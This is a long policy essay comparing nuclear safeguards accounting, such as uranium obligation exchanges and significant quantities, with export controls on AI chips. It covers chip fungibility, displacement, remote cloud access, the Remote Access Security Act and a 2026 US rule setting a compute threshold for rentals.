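Countries that export uranium usually attach conditions to it, known in the trade as obligations, such as peaceful use only and no resale to a third country without consent. These are hard to keep attached because uranium often passes through several countries. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a plausible route for Australian uranium bought by a Japanese utility: a Canadian plant converts it to gas, a French plant enriches it, a Japanese factory makes it into fuel and a British plant reprocesses it after use. Along the way it mixes with uranium from other mines, and nobody can separate it by origin afterwards.

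Regulators therefore track quantities instead of individual atoms. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares the method to banking, where depositors expect the right balance but not the same notes and coins they paid in. The UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024) sets out the rules in detail. For example, suppose an enrichment plant receives 705 kilograms of natural uranium under Australian obligations and 470 kilograms under none.

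1. The operator records the two lots separately, then feeds both into the same centrifuges, where the atoms mix.
2. The plant turns the 1,175 kilograms into 100 kilograms of reactor fuel at 5 percent uranium-235 and 1,075 kilograms of waste. Australian-obligated uranium made up 60 percent of the feed, so 60 percent of each output now counts as Australian-obligated: 60 kilograms of fuel and 645 of waste. Any losses divide in the same proportion.
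3. The operator ships 60 kilograms of fuel to one customer with the obligation in its papers, and 40 kilograms to another without it. Both shipments contain the same mixture, so the second customer receives plenty of Australian atoms and no Australian conditions.
4. The first customer turns out to need its fuel in another country, where a different owner holds 60 kilograms of identical fuel without obligations. If the regulators agree, the owners exchange obligations and nobody ships anything. The fuel that now counts as Australian may contain no Australian uranium.

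Exchanges have to be like for like, so an operator can't move an obligation from 60 kilograms of fuel to 60 kilograms of waste, which is of lower quality. British regulators compare batches of enriched uranium by the mass of uranium-235 in them, and for plutonium they also want the isotopic composition. The physical stock must always match the sum of the entries in the books.

Nuclear material can also carry obligations to more than one country. Australian uranium enriched at an American plant falls under both countries' conditions, and Britain has a separate code for such material. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) concerns the shipment of 186 spent fuel assemblies from a research reactor in Sydney to France. They contain 425 kilograms of uranium under US obligations and 4 kilograms of plutonium, which also carries US obligations even though it formed inside the Australian reactor.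 According to the World Nuclear Association (2015), companies swap material partly to keep their fuel from falling under several agreements at once.

### Enrichment as a measurable mark

This bookkeeping depends on knowing when two lots are equal, and inspectors can measure that for uranium. They can hold a gamma-ray detector against a closed container and estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside. The reading also indicates whether the uranium suits a power station or a bomb.

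Chips carry no such mark. An H100 that reads scans for a hospital is identical to one that runs a chatbot or does calculations for a weapons laboratory. A technician can test whether the chip works and how fast it is, but no test of the chip shows what it has been used for or will be used for next. Evidence of use has to come from elsewhere, such as the operator's logs or a cloud company's checks on its customers. Outside analysts also estimate use separately from ownership, as in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which describes estimates of how much compute developers use for research, training and inference. Baker concludes that treaties on AI would need new methods for checking what hardware is doing, even where inspectors have full access to it. These methods would also have to protect the owner's data.

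The comparison with centrifuges worked well for divisibility but holds only in part here. An idle chip doesn't reveal its owner's purpose, and an idle centrifuge doesn't reveal whether its owner wants reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can sample the gas that comes out of a centrifuge. A chip produces data, which the owner can encrypt or send abroad. Even if an inspector had the complete file of a general-purpose model, it would not reveal the owner's purpose.

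Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, objects in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* to drawing this contrast too sharply. She points out that most proliferation crises were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states negotiated that line instead of deriving it from the technology. She is right, since governments chose the 20 percent threshold and some submarines run on uranium enriched well beyond it. Still, the parties to those disputes usually had a number to argue over. Iran's critics and defenders could agree that it held uranium at 60 percent and disagree about what that meant. The parties to a dispute over a data centre would have no comparable number to indicate its purpose.

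Plutonium fits her argument better. The IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram quantity to nearly all of it, including plutonium separated from spent fuel to make new fuel. Its composition offers much less reassurance than a low enrichment level, so inspectors have to rely more on knowing where it is. If plutonium had been the only route to a bomb, nuclear control might look more like chip control.

### How approved chips free other chips

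Where goods are fungible and their use is invisible, restricting the use of some of them may achieve very little. Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s with no conditions on their use and runs a public chatbot on all of them. A weapons laboratory in the same country has no chips. A foreign government then approves the sale of another 10,000 H100s to the company, for civilian work only. The company moves the chatbot to the new chips and gives the old ones to the laboratory.

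Inspectors could visit the approved chips every day and would find them running only the chatbot. No chips have been diverted, because every approved chip is doing what the licence permits. Yet the laboratory has 10,000 chips, just as if the exporter had sold them to it directly. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in 290 days. This effect is displacement, in which approved goods take over permitted work and free other goods for restricted work.

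The size of the effect depends on what the unrestricted chips were doing beforehand. The approved chips can free only as many as were doing civilian work:

| Unrestricted chips on civilian work before the sale | Chips freed for the laboratory | Approved chips left for new civilian work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The last row fits a government that puts weapons work first. Such a government would already have given the laboratory every chip it wanted, so the sale adds only to civilian computing. Displacement matters most where officials would hesitate to take chips from a profitable or popular service to supply the laboratory.

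Uranium has the same problem. Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* records a complaint by Friends of the Earth Sydney that actual Australian atoms end up in the French and British weapons cycles. The accounting rules permit this, but it matters little which atoms go where if an equal amount stays in civilian use. A stronger complaint is that imports for power stations leave a country more of its own uranium for weapons. Critics of the 2008 nuclear agreement between the United States and India raised this objection because India was short of uranium and kept part of its programme outside safeguards. The US regulator's rule, in NRC's *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, forbids military uses of the Australian material, including submarine propulsion and depleted-uranium ammunition, but does not cover the uranium that the imports replace.

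Displacement also happens in commercial trade. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2024) considers cases where Russian supplies replace enriched uranium elsewhere, and the replaced uranium is then sent to the United States. China's exports may be one such case, and these deliveries may break US rules even if they contain no Russian uranium.

In most countries, comprehensive safeguards keep imported fuel from freeing domestic uranium for weapons, because they cover the domestic uranium too. Rules that apply only to approved chips have the same weakness as the Indian arrangement. If the exporter can't see the other 10,000 chips, it has to treat the sale as adding to the compute available for all of the country's uses.

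Some analysts already compare national totals of computing power without allowing for promises about end use, which is reasonable if displacement is easy. The Washington think tank IFP forecast that in 2026 the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China if it banned all chip exports there and nobody smuggled any. Approving the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's then-newest design, would cut that advantage to less than four times. IFP also notes that, when supply is tight, making older Hopper chips such as the H200 for China uses memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into newer chips for American buyers.

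### Where one chip cannot replace another

The example so far has used identical chips. Real stocks contain different kinds of chips, which are less interchangeable than two batches of uranium at the same enrichment.

Memory is one reason. IFP describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The two have the same peak calculation rate, but the H200 is better at inference, where a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Connections between chips also matter. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia's GB300 chips in linked groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the inference capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both use the same silicon.

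Software can tie a developer to one manufacturer. Most AI programmers learned to write for Nvidia's chips, and moving a program to another design takes work. Switching has been getting easier. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle have all become customers for Google's TPU chips, and that the people who maintain widely used AI software are adapting it to them. In one test with a Chinese model, the latest TPU delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic also runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. For a company with good engineers, then, chips from different makers are fungible, though switching costs money. For one substitution, between two Nvidia chips, IFP estimated that a training cluster of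 B30As would cost about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth.

Some chips are good at inference but poor at large training runs. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under US export limits. It performs only about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100, but its memory is somewhat faster. A developer would need six or seven H20s to match one H100 in training, but far fewer to match it in serving a chatbot.

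This limits displacement for a buyer who has no other chips, but it can make displacement easier for a buyer with a mixed stock. The company in the example could run its chatbot on approved inference chips and free its H100s for training, which is the job they do better. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia's newer systems split even inference between two sets of chips, one for the phase that needs calculation and one for the phase that needs memory. A specialised chip restricts operators less as they get better at matching chips to jobs.

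### H100-equivalents

To add up mixed stocks, analysts need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second / H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that developers now commonly use for training and inference. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 performs about two-thirds as many. A company with 100,000 H100s, 100,000 TPUv7s and 150,000 Trainium2s therefore has about 430,000 H100-equivalents (100,000 + 230,000 + 100,000).

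The inputs to such estimates can be unreliable. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B differ by more than 40 percent from lowest to highest, and Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that the 910C is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. It estimates Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents (range 450,000 to 620,000).

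The larger problem is that the unit measures only peak arithmetic, which better data would not fix. An H200 counts as one H100 despite its extra memory, and an H20 counts as about 0.15 whether it trains models or serves them. Epoch AI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy. Its estimate of the chips smuggled into China has the same limitation, since two shipments of equal size in this unit could differ greatly in what their buyers can do with them. A kilogram of uranium-235 is a more consistent unit, because enrichment can bring material from different stocks to the same final form.

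Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) offers an alternative measure for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The choice of measure changes the trend. In Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grows 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grows 2.6-fold. The gap can be wider for single chips. According to figures from Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity for running agents.

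That tenfold difference would matter to anyone licensing chips by the H100-equivalent. A sale of 400 GB300s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the buyer had been using 10,000 H100s to run agents, those 400 chips could take over the work and free all 10,000 H100s for training.

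## Renting chips across borders

A company can get compute without acquiring chips by renting time on chips that stay in another country, which export lawyers call remote access. Nuclear controls are based on the assumption that whoever holds the material controls its use. When chips are rented, one company holds them but another, often under a different government, decides what they compute.

### How a rented training run works

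Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two recent cases of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly trained AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. US rules barred Nvidia from selling such chips to Chinese customers, but both rentals were legal.

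Up to five parties take part in such a deal, and each can be in a different country. An invented but ordinary example might look like this:

| Party | Role | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Buys the servers and leases them out | United Arab Emirates |
| Data-centre operator | Supplies the building, power and cooling | Malaysia |
| Cloud firm | Manages the machines and sells computing time | Singapore |
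| Tenant | Signs the contract and trains the model | Ireland |
| Tenant's parent company | Pays for the work and uses the model | China |

One company often fills several of these roles. Amazon, for instance, owns chips, runs data centres and sells the computing time.

The training run itself then goes as follows.

1. The tenant and the cloud firm agree on a number of chips and a period. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, note that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them, and that cloud firms often built large clusters to a customer's requirements.
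2. The cloud firm sends the tenant login keys. The tenant's engineers can now work from anywhere.
3. They upload their program and training data. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which takes about nine hours over a link of 10 gigabits per second.
4. They start the job, and the chips run for weeks or months. The program regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model in case something breaks.
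5. They download the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, the 2-terabyte file takes less than half an hour. They can also leave the model where it is and rent more time to run it, and then only questions and answers cross the border.

Tencent's 15,000 B200s have the same peak speed as about 34,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in about 85 days at 40 percent utilisation. INF Tech's chips would need about a year and a half. Tan considers them enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair compared with the largest data centres, which are more than a hundred times as fast, but a developer willing to wait could still train a capable model on INF Tech's chips.

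### Why rules on shipments miss rented chips

US export controls cover the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. In the example, the exporter may need a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia. Once the chips are there, renting them to users abroad doesn't require moving anything on the control list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, addressed cloud computing long before AI chips became a concern. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) held that selling computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Nor was it the exporter of the customer's results. A customer abroad could not be the exporter either, since the regulations require the exporter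 to be in the United States. The main exception was that a provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

Controlling remote use was not a new idea even then. One licence exception for exported computers already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, whether in person or over a network. BIS exempted cloud services from this condition because a cloud spreads its work over many machines, and the condition made little sense where nobody could tell which ones a customer was using. That reasoning was reasonable in 2009, but it fits AI clusters badly. A cloud firm that leases out 15,000 particular chips can list them by serial number, and Heim and Egan point out that customers don't usually share an AI chip.

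Export law has even less reach over data centres inside the United States, because the chips sold to them never cross a border. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company is a subsidiary of a foreign parent.

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is an estimate of everything that might be for rent worldwide, and King thinks the lower one, which is based on press reports, is closer to the truth. Even the lower figure would match Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the US think tank IAPS, calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would add about 60 percent to China's compute. That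 implies a base of 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a base of about 2 million, in which case renting would add about a third.

### Enrichment and irradiation as services

Nuclear technology has a counterpart to renting chips. Most electric utilities with reactors own no centrifuges. They buy natural uranium, deliver it to an enrichment company such as the British-Dutch-German firm Urenco, and pay for the enrichment by the SWU. For one year's fuel for Holdren's large reactor, a utility would hand over 235,000 kilograms of natural uranium, pay for 146,000 SWU and get back 20,000 kilograms enriched to 5 percent. Like a cloud customer, the utility pays according to how much work somebody else's machines do.

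Reactor operators sell neutrons in much the same way. The Maria reactor near Warsaw irradiates uranium targets, and a plant in the Netherlands extracts molybdenum-99 from them, which decays into an isotope that hospitals use in scans. Other reactors irradiate silicon for electronics manufacturers abroad. The neutrons turn a few of the silicon atoms into phosphorus, which changes how the silicon conducts electricity.

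All these services end with a physical delivery. Enriched uranium travels back to the customer in steel cylinders, through ports where officials can stop it, and the governments at both ends normally report the shipment to the IAEA. If relations break down during the contract, the enrichment company still has the uranium. A customer who rents chips for a training run can download the finished weights over an encrypted connection in half an hour, or leave them in the data center. The enrichment company also knows what it is making, because it sets up its plant to enrich uranium to 5 percent rather than 93 percent. A cloud firm may not know whether its chips are training a chatbot or a tool for designing weapons.

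Governments have long treated selling enrichment services as safer than selling centrifuges. They guard centrifuge technology closely but let enrichment companies serve utilities in many countries. They have encouraged this trade because a country with a reliable supplier has less reason to build a plant that could also make bomb material. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to make supply more dependable. If chips resemble centrifuges, the equivalent policy would be to withhold the chips and sell foreign customers remote access to them.

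### The argument that renting gives more control than selling

Heim and Egan made this argument in 2023, in reply to a BIS consultation. A seller of chips can choose their first destination but can't control what happens to them afterwards. A cloud firm can check a customer's identity throughout the contract, knows how much computing the customer has used because it bills for it, and can end access at any moment. A uranium supplier has no comparable power. It can refuse the next delivery, but a power reactor usually runs for a year or more on the fuel already inside.

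They therefore advised against cutting off whole countries. Under their proposal, cloud firms would identify any customer whose use came near 10^26 operations, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of that total. The firms would refuse that much compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. This would affect few honest customers, since a run of that size cost at least $350 million at the cloud prices of the time. If a serious danger appeared later, the government could quickly tighten the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea of cloud firms as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers.

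The US government came close to adopting this view. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip imports by countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia at about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. A country could have gotten more compute by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. The Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect.

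Tan adds that renting out chips can provide intelligence in a way that selling them cannot. US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so Chinese customers of those providers may reveal something of what they are building. But Tan also suspects that this is why Chinese companies mostly rent in other countries. If so, the companies of most interest to Washington are choosing providers that are the hardest for it to monitor.

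Cutting off access also has a limited effect, because it stops future computing but doesn't undo what the tenant has already done. A tenant that downloads the unfinished model every night loses at most a day's work, and can continue on other chips if it finds any. Cutting off access is therefore most effective early in a run, or when the tenant can't get other chips.

Renting chips abroad can also free a company's own chips for other work, as approved sales do. Heim and Egan warned that a rise in small rentals by customers in China might mean that companies were moving minor jobs abroad to make room for training at home. They wanted the Commerce Department to collect regional totals from cloud firms every six months, which would show the trend but not which chips in China had been freed.

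### What the landlord has to know

The argument depends on the cloud operator's willingness to act. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. An operator with such a contract would lose years of income by cutting off its main customer, and it keeps the records that might justify the cutoff. Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia had trouble counting, is itself a cloud company.

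To let outsiders check how much computing power customers rent, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud firms report each large customer's total compute twice a year, backed by billing records and logs. They rate the method as moderately effective, by which they mean that a sophisticated actor could get around it. A dishonest cloud firm could falsify a usage report much more easily than it could deceive a physical inspector, but inspectors can be deceived too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, which alleges that the conspirators hid the smuggling of servers to China by showing inspectors dummy machines with copied serial-number labels. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

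An honest cloud provider still has to find out who its customer is. In the example, a check on the Irish company alone would miss its parent in China. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect the names of a buyer's directors, related companies and owners, with each owner's share, and run them through software that searches sanctions lists and corporate filings. Cloud firms could use the same checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules. But the software finds only what its database contains, and a careful buyer can set up a company with a plausible business and no visible link to the parent.

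Tenants can also divide their work among cloud firms. A developer that wants to perform 10^26 operations in a year could rent a third of the 7,900 H100s it needs from each of three firms instead of renting them all from one. Each firm would see about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Even with some extra compute to make up for the inefficiency of splitting the run, none of the three would reach the 50 percent warning. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets cloud firms find the heavy users they have in common without sharing their customer lists. But all three firms have to take part, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer can spread its work over several jurisdictions as well as several providers.

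The hardest thing to learn is what the chips are doing. Cloud firms promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look inside a job. The bill at least gives an upper limit on the computing a customer did on the firm's machines. Avellar and Grunewald calculate a customer's compute by the same formula as for any training run. A year's lease of 7,900 H100s allows at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and reaching that would take an impossible 100 percent utilisation. The firm can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones.

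Network traffic gives further clues about how chips are being used. Heim and Egan explain that chips in a training run exchange data heavily with one another and little with the outside world. Chips that serve a chatbot send a steady stream of short messages to many addresses, and the stream shrinks at night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes giving inspectors temporary access to code so that they can train a classifier to recognise such patterns. The classifier can then work without seeing the customer's data, but inspectors would have to repeat the process for each new kind of job. The report is optimistic about the method but notes that a model looks much the same whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity.

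*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on tenants who deliberately disguise their work. The classifiers may also misclassify reinforcement learning runs that nobody has disguised, because most of the chips in such a run may be doing inference even though no customers are connected.

Renting therefore gives good control over how much compute a customer uses, if the provider is honest and the customer has not split its work, but much less control over what the compute is used for. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the worst uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, so a customer with such plans could stay far below any threshold. Providers are best placed to catch large general-purpose training runs.

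### Attempts to close the gap

Until 2022 few people saw the 2009 opinion as a problem. BIS (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits this position with helping online software services grow quickly, since providers did not have to treat each use by a customer as a possible export. In 2016 BIS decided that sending properly encrypted technology to a foreign server is not an export until someone abroad receives the means to read it.

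Renting chips across borders became a loophole in the chip controls of October 2022. BIS narrowed it a year later by requiring licences for chips bound for companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre was. The Georgetown research centre CSET thought this dealt with the greatest danger, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, and advised BIS not to restrict American cloud firms that served Chinese customers. In May 2025 BIS warned Americans that they might need a licence to help train a model if they knew it would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries under a US arms embargo. That restriction depended on what the cloud firm knew, so it did little about customers whose plans the firm had never asked about.

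Congress considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it again on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The Senate had still not voted at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

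The bill would add remote access to the list of things that BIS may control, alongside exports and transfers. It would not restrict anyone by itself, because BIS would have to write the rules. The two versions also differ in scope:

- The House text covers access over a network by any foreign person to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. IAPS reads it as broad enough to cover online software, and so possibly the use of finished AI models.
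- The Senate text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure, and only by persons and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS objects that a tenant could avoid it by training on a managed service, where the cloud firm runs more of the software.

The Senate's definition of a tenant may leave another loophole. According to IAPS's summary, it covers entities that are located or headquartered in the named countries, or subject to their jurisdiction, which might not include the Irish subsidiary in the example. The licence conditions that BIS introduced in 2026 for some exported chips are stricter on this point. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that they also restrict rentals by tenants whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country.

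Accounts differ on how much new law BIS needed to regulate remote access. In a statement on the Senate bill, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when bad actors trained models on chips under US jurisdiction. Tan explains more exactly that BIS could already attach conditions to chips it licensed for export, though it had rarely if ever used this power to restrict cloud access, and that it had few tools for data centres on American soil. The question became more pressing in mid-2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to foreign nationals, and a customer sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if BIS now believed it could regulate remote access under existing law, export controls could extend to many cloud services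 they had never covered.

Opponents of cloud controls also had practical objections. Tan reports the argument that Washington can use the controls as leverage only once, and that using them early would give China more reason to make its own chips. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare-earth exports after the US expanded its controls. In Southeast Asia, data-centre owners might buy Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking customers, although China had few to export at the time. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would have avoided some of these problems. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud firms voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but this leaves the decision to the firms, which have the most to lose from reporting.

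In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were preparing their own rule on remote access. The administration issued new restrictions in November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

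## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

The restrictions of November 2026 set a numerical threshold for rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released them on November 16 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency still takes comments and may revise it. They took effect three days later. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.24.

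The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

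### Renting as a use of the chip

Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a significant amount of compute. BIS is still licensing the movement of chips, but renting them out now counts as a use that the supplier has to ask about. News summaries often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a different legal mechanism and would change what the rule covers.

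This approach let BIS leave most of its 2009 opinion on cloud computing in place. The law firm Wiley writes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. BIS also did not have to wait for the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to close what Latham & Watkins call a perceived gap in its powers. But the control applies only to exported chips, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to remain outside section 744.24. BIS describes its target as overseas data centres.

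US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a supplier deliberately avoided finding out. An exporter that sees a small Irish customer paying its bills from Shanghai can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

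Even so, the company has a lighter burden than a government under nuclear safeguards, which has to explain missing plutonium regardless of what its officials knew. An exporter does not breach section 744.24 if its customer lied convincingly, so each extra shell company between a tenant and its parent makes a violation harder to prove.

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Brazil opens with local banks as its customers and later rents a large block of chips to a Chinese developer. Whoever makes that change, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The licence is required even if no chip moves, because US law counts a new end use within a foreign country as a transfer. This resembles nuclear practice quite closely, since conditions such as peaceful use also continue to apply when uranium changes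 owners.

The condition also applies when the chips are built into foreign equipment. Foreign-made goods normally escape US export rules if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers cannot rely on this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. A server built in Taiwan with Nvidia chips is therefore covered in the same way as the chips themselves.

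### Twelve million TPP

A significant amount of compute means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which measures the power of chips as follows:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If the product of speed and bit length differs between bit lengths, the highest product is the chip's TPP. BIS already used this measure for single chips. In a rule of January 2026, for example, it eased the review of sales to China for some chips below 21,000 TPP, such as the H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

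Dividing 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip gives the number that a data centre can rent to covered companies before it needs a licence:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| Google TPUv7 | 36,900 | 325 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in cabinets of 72, so 200 of them fit into three cabinets. Their TPP is high because they are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, 200 GB300s match only about 500 H100s, but by Nexithon Technologies' figures they can run AI agents as well as 5,000 H100s. The threshold therefore allows a tenant with the newest chips to do less training than a tenant with H100s, but to run more than six times as much agent work.

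At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day:

| Size of training run | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 38 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 years |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut them by up to half, but even five years is far too long for anyone who wants to compete at the frontier. A tenant could, however, train a smaller model, such as one in the class of DeepSeek's V3, without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, so 760 such chips could do the work in about five months.

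TPP is a rate, so a tenant above the threshold can perform fewer operations than one below it. A tenant who rents 10,000 H100s for a single day is far above the threshold but performs only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, while one who rents 750 H100s for a year stays below it and performs 27 times as many. Heim and Egan's 2023 proposal would have avoided this by counting a customer's total operations. But a limit on the rate has a practical advantage, because the parties know how many chips a lease covers when they sign it and learn the total operations only as the work proceeds.

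### The threshold compared with a significant quantity

The IAEA's significant quantity and the US compute threshold both mark the point at which officials become seriously concerned, but they have different bases. The IAEA derived its figure from bomb physics, so no negotiator could defend 8 grams or 8 tonnes of plutonium. The US government chose a level of computing power which, in BIS's words, "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models", a description that would fit 400 H100s about as well as 4,000.

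The centrifuge limit in the 2015 Iran agreement is a closer parallel, because it also restricted a rate of work in order to give about a year's warning. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold similarly gives roughly a year's warning of a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If danger is instead thought to begin at 10^26 FLOP, the same warning time implies a threshold ten times higher, at 7,600 H100s. Chips have no equivalent of a bomb's 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so where to set the threshold remains open to dispute.

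If the threshold stays at 12,000,000 TPP while algorithms improve, tenants just below it will be able to train better and better models.

Nuclear operators have to account for amounts far below a significant quantity, whereas section 744.24 requires no licence for chips below 12,000,000 TPP. Small lots of rented compute are therefore much easier to accumulate unnoticed than small lots of plutonium.

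### Linked data centres

The drafters did anticipate one way of dividing the work, and applied the threshold to the total across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud firm therefore can't avoid the rule by renting a Chinese customer 700 H100s in one building and 700 in another if the two operate together. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether those sites might count as linked, and to consider keeping the computing for covered customers separate.

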